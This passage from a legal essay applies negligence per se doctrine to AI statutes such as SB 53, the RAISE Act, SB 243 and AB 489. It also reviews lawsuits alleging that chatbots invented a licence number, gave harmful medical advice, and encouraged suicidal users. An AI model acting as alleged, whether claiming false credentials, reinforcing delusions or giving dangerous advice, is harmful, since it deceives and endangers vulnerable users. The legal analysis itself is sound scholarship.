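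*Robinson v. District of Columbia* (1990), in Open Casebook, shows what the requirement excludes. Barbara Robinson crossed a Washington street between two marked crosswalks, and a police van hit her. She offered to show that pedestrians commonly crossed there and argued that she had acted reasonably. The court held that neither common practice nor the fact that a reasonable person might do the same could excuse her. She had made no attempt to comply. The court contrasted her with the defendant in an earlier case whose brakes had failed although he had done everything a reasonable person would do to keep them within the regulations. (Robinson still won a new trial, because a jury might have found that the van's driver had the last clear chance to avoid her.)

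This excuse therefore makes reasonable care relevant again, but only to how a person tried to obey the statute. The legislature still decides whether the person must obey. The excuse's importance depends on the statute. A driver can hitch a horse every time, so one who fails to do so has rarely taken real care to obey. But even a careful owner will sometimes break a rule that brakes must always work.

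### Confusing requirements

The Third Restatement's excuse for confusion would have helped the Texas driver who misread the red arrow. No excuse on the Second Restatement's list clearly applied to her.

Robinson's case suggests how far the excuse might extend. She pointed to blinking lights at the ends of the two car-park ramps, more lights on the street and a painted stop line, and argued that a reasonable person would have thought the place was a crosswalk. The court treated this as ignorance of the law. She could have argued under section 15(d) that the lights and markings were how the rule was presented to the public, and that they misled her. She would probably still have lost, because the real crosswalks were visible on either side.

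It is less clear whether the excuse covers a statute whose text is confusing. The words "presented to the public" fit signs and signals best, but a business that has only the text to go on could argue that the text is how the requirement was presented to it. A court that follows the Alaska cases can instead refuse to adopt an obscure law. This is better for the defendant because the judge removes the statutory standard altogether, whereas a defendant who relies on an excuse may have to persuade the jury.

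### When obeying is more dangerous

On a Sunday evening in December, Anna Tedla and her brother John Bachek were walking east along Sunrise Highway in New York, pushing baby carriages full of junk and wood. A car travelling in the same direction struck them, injuring her and killing him. They were walking on the right, although a state law adopted in 1933 required pedestrians to keep to the left of the centre line so that they would face oncoming traffic. Very few cars were going east, but heavy Sunday-night traffic was coming west on the side where the law required them to walk.

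The driver's side relied on *Martin v. Herzog* to argue that the violation was contributory negligence as a matter of law. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), the New York Court of Appeals rejected that argument 5–2. Judge Lehman distinguished statutes that require a specific safeguard, such as a lamp, from those that set general rules of the road. He wrote that obeying a safeguard statute "cannot add to the danger", so breaking one without excuse is negligence. A rule of the road works in usual conditions but may cause accidents in unusual ones, and he thought it unreasonable to suppose that the legislature wanted pedestrians to follow a safety rule into greater danger. A pedestrian who ignored the rule without good reason would still be at fault. The two dissenters simply cited *Martin*.

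Lehman reached the right result, but his distinction is weaker than it looks because required safeguards can also increase danger. If a trailer breaks down on a fast road, its driver might have to stand in traffic to repair the lamps. Both Restatements avoid this problem by excusing a violation of any kind of statute when obeying it would be more dangerous than breaking it.

The excuse is still narrower than a general inquiry into reasonableness, because it depends only on a comparison of risks. Eleanor Zeni would have had to cross the street twice to use the pavement, but that inconvenience was no excuse. The pavement was also slippery, and that danger could support an excuse. She had fallen there several days earlier, and the university's director of security had gone to hospital after a fall of his own.

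### How much of the jury's role returns

A concurring judge in *Bauman v. Crawford*, a Washington case from before the 1986 statute, thought the many exceptions showed that courts were really deciding from all the circumstances whether the violator had been negligent. He wanted to return that question to the jury openly. According to the Michigan Supreme Court, Justice Traynor of California, by contrast, feared in a 1947 dissent that a rebuttable presumption might let jurors approve conduct that the legislature had thought dangerous enough to punish.

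Michigan's version gives both of them some support. Its list of excuses is open-ended, and *Zeni* approved an earlier decision, *Lucas v. Carson*, about a car that "inexplicably slid" into another waiting at a traffic signal. There was no sudden emergency, but the court held that evidence of reasonable and prudent driving was enough to send the case to the jury. That is close to an ordinary negligence trial with the burden of proof reversed. California's courts also say they weigh the "benefits and burdens of accident precautions" when deciding whether an excuse is available, which is the calculation juries make in ordinary negligence cases.

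The concurrence in *Bauman* is less convincing about courts that keep the excuses narrow. Robinson's argument that she had behaved reasonably never reached a jury, and neither would a company's argument that its trailer needs no lights. The excuses mostly reopen the question of reasonable care in circumstances that the legislature probably did not have in mind. Michigan goes further, and its approach is harder to reconcile with deference to the legislature.

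### Statutes a court does not adopt

If a statute fails the tests for adoption, the plaintiff may still be able to use the violation as evidence. *The Adoption of an Applicable Statute as an Appropriate Standard of Care*, an article on Alaska law, quotes section 288B of the Second Restatement, under which an unexcused violation is "negligence in itself" if the court has adopted the enactment as the standard of conduct. If the court has not adopted it, the violation "may be relevant evidence" of negligence.

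Whether the court adopts the rule therefore matters more than whether the rule could support a prosecution. In 1943 a California court based civil liability on a traffic rule that could not be enforced criminally because officials had not published it properly. Conversely, when a valid statute is too general to set the standard of care, the jury may be allowed to consider it only as evidence.

The word "may" means that this second route is not always available. The majority in *Brown v. Shyne*, for example, would not let the jury consider the missing licence even as evidence of negligence. The plaintiff also needs an ordinary negligence claim that the evidence can support, and the parents in the Texas child-abuse case no longer had one.

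### Compliance does not prove due care

A defendant who obeyed the statute can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have taken additional precautions. Section 288C of the Second Restatement states this rule, and section 16 of the Third Restatement keeps it. As Kritchevsky summarises it, compliance is relevant to due care but does not determine it. If the haulage company had lit its trailer as the statute required but left it just beyond a blind bend, the jury could consider the lights and still find the company negligent for parking there.

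Obeying a rule can even be careless. In *Tedla*, Lehman quoted a legal encyclopaedia for the view that someone may be at fault for following the rules of the road too rigidly when departing from them would have prevented an injury.

Defendants may find it unfair that a violation can prove negligence when compliance cannot disprove it. The usual answer is that safety statutes set a minimum. A legislature that requires lights has decided that trailers need at least that much, and it may never have considered blind bends. Geistfeld argues that the principle of deference behind negligence per se also governs compliance, so compliance should sometimes protect a defendant. For example, a regulator may have considered the precaution the plaintiff proposes and rejected it because it would cause more harm than it prevented. A court that then lets a jury require that precaution would be overriding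 the kind of judgment that negligence per se requires courts to respect.

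## Applying the steps to AI statutes

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place nearly the same duties on the same companies. Most of those duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that uses more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the two states use the same thresholds. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it cannot set the standard of care for a developer's earlier conduct.

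### A standard the developer writes

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them and how it uses outside assessors. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten. Neither law prescribes a particular test or safeguard. But a developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the law, and in New York the attorney general can seek a penalty for that failure alone.

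This arrangement fits awkwardly with the reasons for borrowing a statute. Minnesota's legislature itself chose the precaution, a label on poison, whereas California and New York require developers to have a plan and follow it but have made no judgment about any precaution in the plan. On Geistfeld's theory, a court therefore has less legislative judgment to defer to. New York courts have a further reason for caution, because they hesitate to treat the violation of even a city ordinance as negligence per se, and a private company has less authority than a city council.

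A plaintiff can answer that the developer has already made the missing judgment by deciding, in Geistfeld's terms, that the burden of a precaution was reasonable in light of the risk, and that the legislature ordered the developer to act on that decision. The developer can hardly complain of poor notice, a concern of the Texas court in *Perry*, because the developer wrote the rule. Some promises are also as definite as a rule about carriage lamps. A court that requires definite conduct could adopt a promise to run a named test before every release and reject a promise in the same document to take "appropriate" steps.

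However, the plaintiff's argument would reward developers for making vague promises, because each specific test they promise gives plaintiffs another standard to enforce. A court that wants to avoid this will probably treat a broken promise as evidence of negligence and let the jury weigh it.

Past cases about technical standards support the same conclusion. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveys a sample of reported decisions on technologies ranging from railways to digital platforms. It sorts the cases by what each standard was supposed to prove, where it came from, whether it applied to the defendant and when it was written. Compliance was almost never conclusive, and noncompliance was "rarely sufficient by itself". Courts often focused less on whether a standard set the required level of care than on whether it would help or mislead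 the jury. Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to reach juries mainly as evidence, often through expert witnesses.

They describe their set of cases as relatively small, and it leaves out unreported rulings. They also count industry custom and company policies as standards, so their overall finding doesn't reliably show how often breaking a statute decides a case. It is more informative about frameworks, which are company policies that a statute makes binding. Lawyers at Hogan Lovells expect plaintiffs to cite companies' governance frameworks, and even aspirational public statements, as evidence of the standard of care.

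### Late reports and false statements

The reporting duties are more definite. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident under the RAISE Act and, according to Pozza and colleagues, 15 days under SB 53. But a late report cannot have caused the incident it describes, so only someone hurt afterwards could base a claim on the delay. She would have to show that officials would have acted on a prompt report in time to protect her. New York also exempts these reports from its public-records law, so she cannot easily argue that she would have read the report and stopped using the model.

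One reporting duty is more useful to plaintiffs. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, New York requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This duty is evidently meant to protect people in immediate danger, and the authority may be able to reach them.

Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A jury would still have to decide whether the statement was reasonable, so adopting this rule as the standard of care adds little to an ordinary negligence claim.

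### A skipped test and three injured neighbours

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model before release to see whether it gives expert-level help with chemical weapons. In March 2027 the developer skips the test to meet a launch date. A customer in New York uses the model to make a toxic gas and releases it in a block of flats, seriously injuring three neighbours.

The developer will first argue that this is the wrong type of harm. The RAISE Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. SB 53 uses the same figures. Three injuries fall far short, so the neighbours' claim could fail like the one in *Gorris*, where the owner's sheep drowned but the law was meant to prevent disease.

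The neighbours have the better argument. The threshold of fifty refers to how many people the risk could harm, not how many were injured. A precaution against a gas that could kill hundreds also protects the three people nearest to a small release. The Act's definition of a critical safety incident supports this reading, because it includes "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" and sets no minimum number of victims. The neighbours would still have to show that the model's help created a risk on that scale. If it could only have helped someone poison a stairwell, the risk falls outside the Act. The Act also excludes risks from information that was already publicly available in substantially similar form, so the developer will look for the same instructions in public sources.

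Causation is harder to prove here because a test only produces information, which someone must then act on, whereas a lamp directly makes a buggy visible. The neighbours must show that the test would have revealed the danger, that the developer would have responded, and that the customer would have failed without the model's help. To show what the test would have revealed, they could ask an expert to run it on the released model. If the framework commits the developer to withhold any model that fails, that commitment may establish how the developer would have responded. If the framework only requires executives to consider the results, the neighbours have to prove what those executives would have done.

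Suppose the jury thinks it 80% likely that the test would have revealed the danger, 70% likely that the developer would then have blocked such requests, and 60% likely that the customer would then have failed. The chance that the test would have prevented the injuries is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34%. A civil plaintiff ordinarily has to show that causation is more likely than not, and 34% falls short of that even though each step is likely on its own. Jurors rarely calculate this way, but a defence lawyer can make the same point in words. The developer can also blame the customer's crime, and the Act expressly preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else is responsible. The neighbours' best reply is that the test existed to guard against this kind of crime.

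The launch date does not excuse a developer that chose to skip the test, because the developer did not try to comply. If its testing contractor had gone out of business the day before, the developer could argue that it had used reasonable care, but it would have to explain why it did not postpone the release. The excuse that complying would have been more dangerous than not complying might apply if the new model was urgently needed to replace one that was already hurting people. A company that wrote the requirement itself has a weak argument that the requirement was confusing.

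The developer's safest course would have been to change the framework before the launch. The Act allows a material change if the developer publishes it with a justification within thirty days. A developer that first properly removes the test from the framework may not break any promise by skipping it. The neighbours could still bring an ordinary negligence claim and use the deleted promise as evidence that the developer knew about the danger.

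### When only the attorney general can enforce the Act

The developer will also argue that the RAISE Act leaves enforcement to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Section 1427 provides that nothing in the Act shall "establish, authorize or create a private right of action associated with violations". But section 1424 provides that the Act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law".

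The developer's best textual argument rests on the phrase "associated with violations", which is broader than "under this article" and arguably covers a negligence claim that relies on a violation. But section 1427 only stops the Act from creating a claim, and the neighbours' claim comes from the common law. Negligence per se was existing law in New York long before 2027, so section 1424 appears to preserve it. A legislature that wanted to exclude it could have copied the broader bar in California's privacy statute. The clause about blaming someone else also supports the neighbours, because it refers to "any alleged harm, injury or damage", which would be odd if the legislature expected no suits by injured people.

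Under this reading, a court may borrow the Act's standard but does not have to. The legislature declared that it wanted "more transparency", which suggests the law was meant to inform officials and the public. In the same sentence, it said that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. Safety need not be a statute's only purpose, so the neighbours can rely on that statement about due care.

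Under SB 53, likewise, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties. In California the neighbours would invoke the presumption of negligence in Evidence Code section 669. The size of the penalties also weakens one of the objections in *Perry*, that damages would be out of proportion to the punishment. Three injured people might recover less than the maximum fine, although the victims of a catastrophe could claim a thousand times more.

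### Rules about what a chatbot tells its users

Two California laws that took effect on 1 January 2026 are closer to traditional safety statutes. SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. As enacted in 2025, it requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled. They must also maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal content, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services. An operator that knows a user is a minor must remind that user at least every three hours to take a break.

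SB 243's three-hour reminder rule is very definite, and its protocol requirement is plainly meant to protect users from suicide. However, operators write some of the protocol's details themselves, which raises some of the same difficulty as frameworks. Negligence per se also matters less under SB 243 because the law lets injured people sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The doctrine would mainly be useful in a broader negligence suit, where a violation could establish breach.

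The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) forbids terms or phrases in an AI system's advertising or functionality that imply a licensed human health professional is providing the care or advice. *California § 4999.9* (2025) gives the relevant licensing boards jurisdiction over violations, and the boards may seek injunctions, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee. As with the RAISE Act, public enforcement does not by itself prevent a court from borrowing the statutory standard.

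AB 489 protects people who seek health advice, and the harm it targets is reliance on a credential that does not exist. Pennsylvania alleges in its suit against Character Technologies that a chatbot invented a physician assistant's licence number (ArentFox Schiff, *AI in Health Care*, 2026), and AB 489 would fit those facts. The law fits less well where a chatbot merely sounds confident, because a user who knows he is talking to software may not think a licensed human is answering. Causation also fails if a user would have followed the advice without any suggestion of a licence.

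Excuses will probably matter more here than for frameworks. A developer can decide whether to run a test, but it cannot fully control what a chatbot says. A company that trained and tested its model not to claim a licence, and monitored it after release, could argue that it tried to comply, as a driver could if well-maintained brakes failed.

### The first suits

Plaintiffs have pleaded negligence per se against chatbot makers in at least three suits. The table compares the dates of the injuries with the dates of the statutes.

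| Suit | Statute | Injury | In force at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Florida law on simulated sexual activity online | February 2024 | Yes |
| *Winters v. OpenAI* | California ban on unlicensed medicine (§ 2052) | July 2025 | Yes |
| *Winters v. OpenAI* | AB 489 (§ 4999.9) | July 2025 | No |
| *Lines v. OpenAI* | California ban on unlicensed medicine (§ 2052) | March 2025 | Yes |
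| *Lines v. OpenAI* | AB 489 (§ 4999.9) | March 2025 | No |

In *Garcia*, Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. She relied on a Florida criminal statute that prohibits intentionally simulating sexual activity live online for a viewer whom the offender knows, or should know, to be under sixteen. The defendants answered that she had alleged no simulated sexual activity. In its *Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted several sexual exchanges but said both sides had offered only conclusory statements about whether the exchanges met the statute's definition, so it let the negligence per se count proceed.

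That is weak support for later plaintiffs, because the court did not discuss whether a company "intentionally" simulates anything when its model generates a message, or whether suicide is the type of harm the statute was meant to prevent. Its ruling on duty is more useful. The court held that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control that risk, which was enough for a duty of care at that stage. A plaintiff who is owed such a duty avoids one of the main problems in *Perry*. The court may never say more about the count, because Character.AI and Google reportedly settled with five families in January 2026, as ArentFox Schiff notes.

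The two California suits, both filed in July 2026, contain nearly identical counts. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed Scott Winters, a pastor, with a nervous system disorder, encouraged him to stay in a recliner, and dismissed the groin pain that preceded a near-fatal pulmonary embolism (blood clots in the lungs). Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* for Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his belief that he was Jesus and encouraged him before he attempted suicide. Each count relies on the ban on unlicensed medicine and, in the alternative, on AB 489.

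The alternative should fail in both cases. Both complaints state that § 4999.9 became operative in January 2026, but neither count explains how OpenAI could have violated it in 2025. They also attribute a passage about AI developers to subdivision (a)(1), but the published subdivision gives the licensing boards jurisdiction, so a lawyer who reuses the count should check the citation.

The ban on unlicensed medicine was in force, but it applies only if a court decides that a company practises medicine when its software answers health questions. If the court does, OpenAI can cite *Brown v. Shyne*, the New York case in which a missing licence did not show careless treatment. Winters can reasonably answer that he alleges bad advice as well as a missing licence. But if he proves that the advice was bad, he will have proved most of an ordinary negligence claim. Section 669 would add a burden on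 OpenAI to justify the violation.

Lines has a further problem with causation. His count cites ChatGPT's advice about nerve pain and medication as its example of unlicensed practice, but the conversations he blames for his suicide attempt were mostly about religion. Those conversations fit better with his ordinary negligence claims, which are based on the chatbot's design and lack of warnings.

KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) shows that families were still pursuing related suits on 1 December, and no ruling on either negligence per se count appears to have been reported. A newer case may avoid the timing problem. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes an October 2026 suit by the parents of a woman who died that year. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication.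 If the advice also dates from 2026, AB 489 was in force, but the parents would still need to show that ChatGPT implied the advice came from a licensed human.

### Federal preemption

A valid federal law can displace, or preempt, state law. Pozza and colleagues say the RAISE Act is in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace a patchwork of state AI laws with federal legislation. The White House published recommendations for such legislation in March 2026, but they do not preempt state law.

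If Congress acts, the effect on negligence suits will depend on the law's wording. A law that displaced only state AI statutes would remove the standard a plaintiff wants to borrow but leave ordinary negligence in place. A law that displaced state "requirements" could also displace ordinary negligence claims, because the United States Supreme Court has read that word in a medical-device statute to include common-law duties. If Congress set its own safety rules and preserved state tort claims, many state courts would treat a violation of those rules as negligence per se, despite Kritchevsky's objection that Congress does not make state policy.
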